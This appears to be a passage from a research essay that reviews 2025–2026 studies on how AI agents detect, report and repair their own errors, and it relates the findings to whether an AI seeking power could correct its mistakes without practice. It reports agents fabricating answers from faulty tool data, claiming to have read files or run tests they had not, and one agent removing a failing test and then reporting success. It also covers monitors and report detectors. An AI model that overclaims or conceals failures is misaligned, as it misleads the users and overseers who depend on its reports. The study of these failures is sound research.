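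Other tests suggest that reasoning has not made models good at reviewing finished work. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models keep reflecting after reaching a first answer, they mostly confirm it. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. That figure would be low for any model whose first answers are usually right, and it leaves out mistakes the model fixed before reaching its first answer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate code more leniently when they have just written it than when they see the same code in a fresh conversation, and that more reasoning does not consistently remove the difference.

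### Errors with and without an error message

An agent gets more help noticing its errors than a model answering a question does, since its tools return results at every step. A loud failure comes with an explicit error message, while a silent failure produces a result that looks normal but is wrong.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two directly. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency, for 1,920 trials in total. In most trials, software between the agent and its tools disrupted one tool call. It made the call time out, removed the tool, rejected the call as if someone had renamed a parameter, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Each fault happened only once and later calls worked normally, so an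 agent that suspected a problem could usually repeat the call.

Another model then read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its judgements matched a human's in 86% of sampled cases.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Agent treats it as a problem | Run ends in the same state as a fault-free run |
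|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | Error message | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | Error message | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | Error message | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | Normal-looking result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. The three loud faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to spot a wrong value it has to compare the value with what it should expect, for instance by realising that a car's fuel level is higher than its tank can hold.

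Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong (first row), so some of their reports in trials with a fault may also be false alarms. If false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, a wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials that would not have had a false alarm: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). The same correction gives about 88% for loud faults.

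The last column shows that silent faults barely changed the final state of the simulated setting, such as which files exist or which bookings the agent has made. Kraishan's comparison would miss an agent that reads a wrong number and passes it on to the user, because that doesn't change the final state. Small effects would also be hard to see, because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

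Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers from 2,100 runs in which four agents faced faults in real files, databases and web requests. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data, and in 15.3% of runs where the system refused permission. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported a total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750.

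Agents seem to invent answers because they accept faulty data, rather than because repeated failures leave them short of steps. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agent took the result at face value and repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues also kept the place and timing of a fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to wrong answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16% when the tool returned a plain statement that the data were unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the agent that recovered most often, the rates were 25% and zero. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly concluded that agents honestly report failures they are notified of, but have trouble when they must infer the failure themselves.

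Agents can't fairly be expected to notice every silent failure. The number 32,000 isn't suspicious in itself, and an agent could discover the missing rows only by counting them or finding a second source. But a plan still fails whether the error was undetectable or the agent was careless.

In ordinary software, engineers write error messages so that people notice failures, but an opponent wants the other side's failures to go unnoticed. Investigators who discover a conspiracy may keep quiet and watch it, and a company that finds an intruder in its network may feed the intruder false data. An AI trying to seize power would therefore probably face a larger share of silent failures than an agent fixing software, and silent failures are the kind agents miss most.

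### Whether reasoning or a reminder helps

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning variant and an ordinary variant from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but they recovered no more often.

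Kaynar and colleagues found evidence that seems to contradict this. When they made the same agents act without writing out any reasoning, the share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for every agent and every type of fault. The share of correct answers did not change, so writing out reasoning mainly led agents to admit failure instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

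Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with itself, which better isolates the effect of reasoning. Kraishan did the same with Claude, with and without extended thinking, but DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are separate models with different training, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. Kraishan also counted only what agents said. A reasoning model that spotted a bad value, said nothing and tried something else would be counted as not noticing it. That could explain why these models seemed to notice less yet changed course more, though not why they recovered no more often. Duan and colleagues likewise describe errors that agents resolve without acknowledging them. Kraishan's result is weak evidence that reasoning makes agents less likely to notice errors, because the study covered only three pairs and the difference was clear mainly in the Qwen models.

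Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. Only the two variants of Claude Haiku 4.5 received it, and their detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. An agent can report missing data only if it notices that data is missing. The instruction cut wrong answers after a permission error from 15% to 6%, but after partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

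A second model monitoring the first had the same problem. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model that stepped in once an error had appeared, which reduced wrong answers overall from 17.3% to 10.8%. But in 224 of 324 runs with the partial-data fault, no error ever appeared, so the stronger model did nothing before the run ended.

### Mistakes that agents make themselves

In these experiments the original fault lay in a tool, and the agent's mistake was to trust it. Agents also make many mistakes without a faulty tool. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one, and model judges checked whether the agent later acknowledged going wrong. In 38.5%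 of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When agents did notice, it was usually because an error message had appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The results differed greatly by type of work. In programming, agents failed to spot the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed it. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, which left agents unable to tell whether a fix had worked. The programming result is encouraging for the argument about practice because agents can do well without noticing most mistakes themselves, but they then depend on tests that someone has to write.

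In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents through command-line tasks. They recreated each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict. Agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and even the best agent caught only 71.5%. Solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct 51.5% of the time.

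That last figure is low, even though about 90% of correct solutions passed, because most first solutions were wrong. The averages are consistent with about 31 of every 100 first solutions being correct. The agent passes 28 of those 31. It catches 42 of the 69 wrong ones and passes the other 27, so only 28 of the 55 solutions it passes are correct.

This makes checking least informative where an agent lacks practice. With the same checks, a solution that passes has a 95% chance of being correct on a familiar task where 90% of first solutions are correct, but only an 11% chance on an unfamiliar task where 5% are. The checks themselves might also be worse on an unfamiliar task, because an agent that misunderstands the task will probably test for the wrong thing. A high error rate p therefore also makes it harder for the agent to know when it can stop looking for errors, so practice and detection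 are less separate than the formula implies.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

An agent may fail to notice an error because it has no evidence of one, or because it ignores the evidence it has. Wang and colleagues looked for ignored evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the mistaken belief or action appeared in the trace before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The run in which an agent renamed itself and waited for a reply is an extreme example of this.

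In 41 runs, the agents never mentioned the evidence. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one, an agent assigned to check the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified. The agent that made the error, or the agent directing it, flagged a problem on its own in only 17 of the 95 runs.

A sample of failed runs cannot show how often agents correct their errors. Suppose agents make a serious error in 1,000 runs and correct it in 900. The other 100 fail, and someone who studied only those would conclude that agents hardly ever correct their errors, when they corrected 90%. Successful runs might also contain warnings that agents ignored without failing. And a reader who goes through a trace looking for what went wrong can spot contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

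The annotator was also a model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues have no second, human set of annotations to compare with its work. As a partial check, they compared the step Claude marked as the start of each error with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, though the start of an error is not quite the same as the decisive step. Nearly all the runs came from two older systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, answering questions. The study is good evidence that agents can fail even when they have the necessary information, but poor evidence of how often they fail that way now.

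### Comparison with people

People do well when they check someone else's work at leisure. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people without special expertise examine most of the puzzle solutions, and they agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4 found the right step about half the time. Rahman and colleagues report a similar gap for newer models. Two annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake in a long run (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, picked the same step as the annotators in fewer than a third of runs. However, finding the exact step is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and annotators can agree on the wrong step.

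These annotators only had to look for mistakes. An agent has to notice its errors while carrying out a plan, so it should be compared with people doing the same, who are much less reliable than people who are only checking. Kraishan points to research on pilots and other operators, who tend to accept wrong output from an automated system when nothing in its presentation suggests a fault. Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that people keep investing in a failing course of action because they chose it. So an agent might miss many errors and still be no worse at noticing them than a person at work. People still complete large projects they have never rehearsed, perhaps because colleagues, customers and rivals point out many of the mistakes they miss. An AI acting in secret would have fewer people to point out its mistakes.

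### The newest models

Agents have quickly become better at handling obvious failures. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a working copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems, and made some of the agents' requests fail. On a set of familiar tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case in which recovery was possible. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, completed 72 of 96 runs on the same set with a neutral reminder, and 82 with more specific guidance.

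Gupta measured whether agents finished the job, not whether they noticed the fault. The surrounding software recorded which operations had taken place and handled some of the recovery, and the instructions supplied the exact text the agents had to enter. Success under those conditions does not show that Sol would question a plausible wrong number. In Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment, another recent model, DeepSeek-V4, ended 5.5% of its runs with a confident wrong answer, but the figure was 27.2% when the fault was partial data.

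## Do agents report success they did not achieve?

A false success report is an agent's claim to have done something that it did not do or did not check. An agent that believes its own false report stops correcting its work, so any remaining errors go unfixed.

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s. When an attempt fails, the agent notices with probability c and tries again, and it continues until it is satisfied. If the attempts are independent and the agent never rejects a good result, the chance that it ends with a good result is

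s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success (s = 50%), an agent that never notices a failure ends up right half the time. One that notices 60% of its failures ends up right 71% of the time, and one that notices 90% ends up right 91% of the time. These figures assume unlimited retries, so the agent can improve on them only by making better attempts or noticing more of its failures.

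### Unchecked, misread and concealed failures

A failure is unchecked if the agent never verifies whether its work succeeded. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a coding agent that told its user all tests had passed, though it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests.

An agent misreads a failure when it looks at the evidence and draws the wrong conclusion. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it signed off, the model restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change, and so found nothing wrong. An agent can also misread its results when a tool fails silently.

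An agent conceals a failure if it knows about the failure and reports success anyway. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests and put a tick beside the item.

A high rate of false success reports is evidence of poor self-correction only to the extent that agents believe what they report. When an agent does not check for a failure or misreads it, the agent itself is mistaken, which counts against the view that correction can replace practice. Concealed failures do not count against that view, because the agent has detected the problem and only the user is misled. An AI trying to seize power, for example, would want an accurate account of its own progress, whatever it told people.

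The trace often shows whether the agent failed to check its work, misread the result, or concealed the failure. If the trace contains no action that could have revealed the failure, the agent did not check. If it contains such an action and the agent then reasons as though the result were good, the agent misread it. The clearest evidence of concealment is an agent acknowledging the failure in its reasoning and then denying it in its report. But a trace without such an acknowledgment does not rule out concealment, because many traces contain little reasoning. Only 11.5% of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied included any separately recorded reasoning, and the typical entry was 40 characters long.

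Experimenters can also instruct the agent to report its failures accurately. If it does so immediately, it probably already had the information.

### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure false reports when agents have working tools and achievable tasks. They asked 12 agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files in five scenarios: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. Every collection fit in the proprietary models' context windows. The researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, and their instructions gave it no reason to mislead anyone.

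A program then searched each trace for text from every file. A file counted as opened if the agent, or any helper it had started, saw even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unopened files.

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs: claimed to have read everything | Incomplete runs: did not mention the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
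|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
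| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini refused the three scenarios that involved code, so its figures come from 40 runs, compared with 100 for each of the other models. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews.

Some of the claims were far from true. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and missed all three faulty ones. But in another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

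Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Skipping files caused the extra misses, not the false claim itself. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But an agent or user who knows that files were skipped can go back and review them.

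Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models with and without subagents (helper agents that do part of the work and report back). Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects found from 50% to 70%. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, but misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete. One possible reason for the misleading reports is that the main agent trusts its subagents' claims about what they have read. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

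These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the defects because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. But real work also includes long, tedious tasks that an agent could finish but doesn't.

### Reports from ordinary programming work

SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, gives a better idea of how common false reports are in practice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports with the traces and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Zhang searched 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and from the research organisation Transluce's own work, and found severe misrepresentation of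 success in about 2%. The figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, while Zhang counted only severe cases.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a user reported missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure they existed, but the user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent could diagnose the fault easily once it looked, but it needed the user to tell it that there was one.

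A report can also mislead by leaving things out. The typical session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions, and the typical final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the trace. The amount omitted is also a poor warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

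Their finding about plans is more relevant to self-correction. When an agent followed its stated plan, its report resembled what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this does not prove that the reports were false. But an agent that resumes a job in a fresh session may rely on such a report, and could mistake planned steps for completed ones.

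Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method proved unreliable. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the trace supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. It classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it only 56% of the time. The model had classed 67% of those claims as supported, while they classed only 36% as supported. They therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure, which is probably too low.

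### Do agents know that their reports are false?

OverclaimBench counts a claim as false if it contradicts the agent's own trace, whatever the agent intended, but its results still give some clues about what agents know. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents had simply lost count of a few files, these claims should have been most common among agents that had nearly finished.

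The wording of some reports also suggests that the agent knew it had not read everything. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. An agent that thought it had read them all would have had no obvious reason to choose such careful words. But a model could also have learned this style from its training without keeping track of what it had read.

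Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete, because graders often can't tell whether the agent did the work. If so, an agent might write "I read every file" because successful reports usually contain such a sentence, without consulting its trace or intending to deceive. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

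*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* likewise notes that models caught overselling their work act embarrassed and then do it again, whereas people would typically become defensive or cover it up. This looks more like a habit than deliberate deception. The habit can still interfere with correction, because the false claim stays in the trace and the agent may later treat it as fact.

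OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though those flags are not specific to false reports. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two of its tests, the successors to GPT-6 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

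The models couldn't have learned from an instruction which file was missing, so they must have already had that information or been able to find it in their traces. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, however, a similar instruction did not help agents when a tool silently left out data. Some false reports therefore reflect an agent's unwillingness to admit problems more than an inability to detect them.

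### Checking the result instead of the report

An end-state check examines what the agent has changed, not what it says. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, use such checks in ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace they developed with Microsoft. Agents handle 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim, by talking to a simulated customer or employee and changing records in a database. A program then compares the final database with what the task required. The agent fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain requirements.

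Each agent attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, in 66.5% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3%. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so neither a valid action nor a normal ending was good evidence of success. Li and colleagues describe some agents that carried on as if a failed action had worked, and others that changed the wrong record while reporting success. A failed attempt does not necessarily involve a false report, though, because the agent may admit that it failed.

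Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts at 47.5% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, this would have happened on only about 0.03% of tasks. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and simply retrying those tasks would often have failed again.

Retries would have helped some other models a great deal. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4% of the tasks. With a perfect check of the end state, it could have stopped at its first success. This would have been safe only because ThinkingBox restored the database before each attempt. In a real company, a wrong refund from the third attempt would still be in the database during the fourth.

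An agent working alone can apply the same remedy if it can observe the result and knows what the result should be. Reading the customer's record after issuing a refund will show whether the refund went through, but the agent must also reread the original request to see whether it chose the wrong order. ThinkingBox's checks were written with the right answer already known, whereas an agent has to work it out. This may be one reason why the agents that Luo and colleagues tested accepted so many of their own wrong solutions.

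Some checks require no judgement about the answer. An agent in OverclaimBench could have compared the files it had been asked to review with those it had opened. The software around the model could do this at the end of every run and send the agent back to work if any files were unopened.

A model can also compare a finished report with the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra checks each claim in a report for the kinds of error they had found. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Claude Haiku 4.5 was much too lenient. The choice of model and instructions therefore probably matters a lot, although the two tests used different claims and measures.

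An agent could run such a detector on its own draft report without human help. The detector would catch a claim that the agent had run tests when it had not, but it would miss a claim that matched the trace and was false because a tool had returned a wrong value or someone had deceived the agent.

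## After noticing an error, can agents find the cause and repair it?

An agent that notices a mistake still has to find the cause and fix it. The chance that it succeeds is r in the formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − dr).

### How often agents repair their errors

Duan and colleagues built a dataset called ReInBench to follow errors from their first appearance to their repair. It covers 1,259 traces and 1,403 errors that agents made in the ordinary course of their tasks. In 986 of the traces, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 used desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 worked on websites.

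Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently marked the errors in each trace. Three researchers checked every mark and reread the whole trace together wherever the models disagreed. Each error had its own criterion for repair, and it counted as repaired only if the trace showed that the criterion was met. If an agent typed an airport code into the wrong box, for example, the criterion might be that the code appears in the right one. The agent could undo the mistake or find another route, and did not have to acknowledge it. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the trace has no identifiable point where the agent recognised the problem. If a mistake came back after a repair, it counted as a new error.

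Agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (32.8%). The gap is hard to interpret because the web tasks also used a different model and different software around it. Among the desktop agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. On tasks where all three models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about seven months older, repaired 43.8%, so easier tasks do not fully explain Sonnet 4.5's higher rate.

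These percentages measure dr, since an error the agent never noticed counts as unrepaired. If both Claude models made errors on 5% of steps, the newer one's higher repair rate would raise the chance of getting through 100 steps with no surviving error from 6% to 18%. That is a threefold improvement in one generation, but the agent would still fail most of the time. None of the four models is among the strongest today, so current agents may do considerably better.

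Successful repairs were usually quick, coming a median of two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically took about one step to recognize an error, and in 73.3% of the desktop cases with a visible moment of recognition, they repaired it within two more steps. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. The medians exclude errors that agents never repaired, so they don't show how quickly a typical error is repaired.

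The three desktop models also tended to succeed at repair on different tasks. Of the tasks where at least one model made errors and repaired them all, just one model did so on 52.9%, and all three did on only 7.8%. These differences may reflect each model's particular weaknesses, but some of the variation is probably chance because each model attempted each task only once.

### Repairing an error and completing the task

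ReInBench has 727 runs with at least one error and a recorded outcome. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. These rates alone are not enough to conclude that full repair triples the chance of success or that partial repair has no benefit.

The figures are only a correlation, however. On an easy task, an agent is more likely to repair its errors and also more likely to finish, even if the repairs contribute nothing. Partial repair is also possible only in runs with at least two errors. The agents that repaired only some of their errors had therefore often made more of them to begin with, which makes partial repair look less useful than it is.

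Still, there is good reason to expect little from partial repair, because one remaining error can ruin the result. A flight booking with the right airport but the wrong date is still wrong. If a run contains several errors that would each ruin the result, and the agent repairs each with a probability of 55%, it succeeds 55% of the time with one such error, 30% with two and 17% with three. Some errors are harmless, which is presumably why a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded. Even when the agent repaired every known error, 40% of runs failed.

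Rahman and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting an agent as having recovered from its first mistake only if it goes on to solve the task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Duan and colleagues' because the tasks differ, but the stricter definition is closer to what matters in a dangerous undertaking, where success depends on the whole plan.

A model can also be good at repairing errors and still not get far in a long task. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend a Python program step by step, with one chance to fix the code after each failed test. GPT-5 got furthest and repaired the most, but some smaller models repaired well and got only moderately far. How far a model got was only partly correlated with how well it repaired its code.

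Testing whether a repair changes the outcome requires running the same attempt with and without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with a small model, Qwen3-14B, on simulated household tasks. At one point in each run, they replaced what the agent saw with what it had seen two actions earlier, then split the run into two copies. In one, the surrounding software checked the room again and showed the agent the result. In the other, the agent carried on without this update.

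When the agent looked again immediately after the false observation, 17 of 106 tasks changed from failure to success and 10 changed from success to failure. The net gain was 6.6 percentage points, but with so few tasks the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of 16 points. When the agent's information had been correct, looking again turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. In a separate set of tasks where nothing was wrong, asking the agent to rethink its plan without looking again lowered the success rate by 14.9 points.

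Xiao and colleagues also tried a version in which the software looked at the room again but hid the result from the agent. Looking again had rescued ten tasks when the agent saw the result, and it still rescued eight of those ten when the result was hidden. So most of these rescues did not depend on the agent finding out what had been wrong. The interruption itself may have helped by getting the agent to change its approach.

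### Do agents learn from an earlier repair?

An agent that got better at repairing errors as a run went on would be practising during the task. To look for this, Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error 76.0% of the time when it was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of the time when it was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse the feedback and corrective actions from the first repair.

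The same pattern could appear with no learning at all. Suppose that half of all error types are easy, with a 90% chance of repair, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average is 55%, close to the real figure for desktop tasks. An error that an agent has already repaired was probably an easy one:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

Another error of the same type is then equally likely to be easy, so the agent's chance of repairing it is

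0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 77%

For an error of a different type, the chance stays near the average of 55%. The example comes close to the observed 76.0% and produces most of the gap, although its agent has learned nothing.

Some types of error are harder to diagnose than others. Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, gave models partly completed plans containing 14 types of error and scored how well they diagnosed each. GPT-4o mini scored 58 out of 100 when a tool call lacked a parameter, but only 32 when the plan contained a redundant call, which wastes effort without causing a visible failure. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82 and 69.

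The way Duan and colleagues count pairs may also exaggerate the effect. A run in which the agent makes and repairs the same mistake five times contributes ten pairs, so a few runs that repeat one easily repaired mistake could strongly influence the 76.0%.

The speed of repair is somewhat better evidence of learning. When agents repaired two errors of the same type, the second repair took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% for errors of different types. These figures include ties, which must be common when a typical repair takes two steps. Without learning, the second repair should be slower about as often as it is faster, so ties in 59% of cases would produce the 79.4%. That share of ties is high, so learning may explain part of the result.

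Even so, in each pair of errors of the same type, the agent repeated a mistake it had already repaired, so it had not learned from the first repair to avoid the error. To measure how much it did learn, researchers could split a run just before the second error, as Xiao and colleagues did with theirs, delete the first error and its repair from one copy of the trace, and compare how the agent performs from each copy.

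### Finding the cause

An agent can repair a symptom of an error and leave the cause in place. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that planned a trip and mistook the nightly price of their lodging for the price of the two-night stay. A later check found an arithmetic mistake in the budget for food and activities, and the agents corrected it. Neither that check nor any other caught the wrong lodging total.

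Many of the mistakes in a trace are symptoms of this kind. Rahman and colleagues had models classify 6,967 mistakes as either new faults or consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these actions were new faults, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes and 74% of memory mistakes. The percentages are approximate because two judge models agreed only moderately on this distinction. An agent is most likely to notice a rejected command, but the false belief behind it may be several steps back.

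*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B find the causes of errors. Both models came out in April 2025, about a year before the benchmark. They read records of past attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, science experiments and group travel planning. For each attempt, they had to say whether it contained a failure worth addressing (detection), mark the steps where the failure occurred (localisation) and explain what had gone wrong (diagnosis). A model passed localisation only if the steps it marked overlapped substantially with those in the reference answer.

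GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each passed all three stages on fewer than 30% of the records. They got detection right about 94% of the time, which is less impressive given that the researchers had selected attempts that contained failures. The models failed most often at diagnosis. Even when given the right steps, GPT-4.1 named the right kind of failure only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%.

The researchers then placed agents that had seen a past failure in a new attempt, just before a similar failure would occur. For failures confined to a single step, agents avoided the new failure 48.5% of the time when the model had passed all three stages on the earlier failure, and 37.3% otherwise. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21% when the model had found the right steps but misdiagnosed the cause, so finding the steps didn't help by itself. A wrong explanation of the right step may mislead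 an agent more than no explanation does. But failures that are hard to explain may also be hard to avoid, so this result too is only a correlation.

Unlike these models, an agent can test its diagnosis during a task by trying something, but it lacks hindsight.

Causes are harder to find in long runs. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs in which the typical root cause lay 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 13.2% of them. Their own method, which also checks whether an agent was following an instruction that was already wrong, found it in 24.1%.

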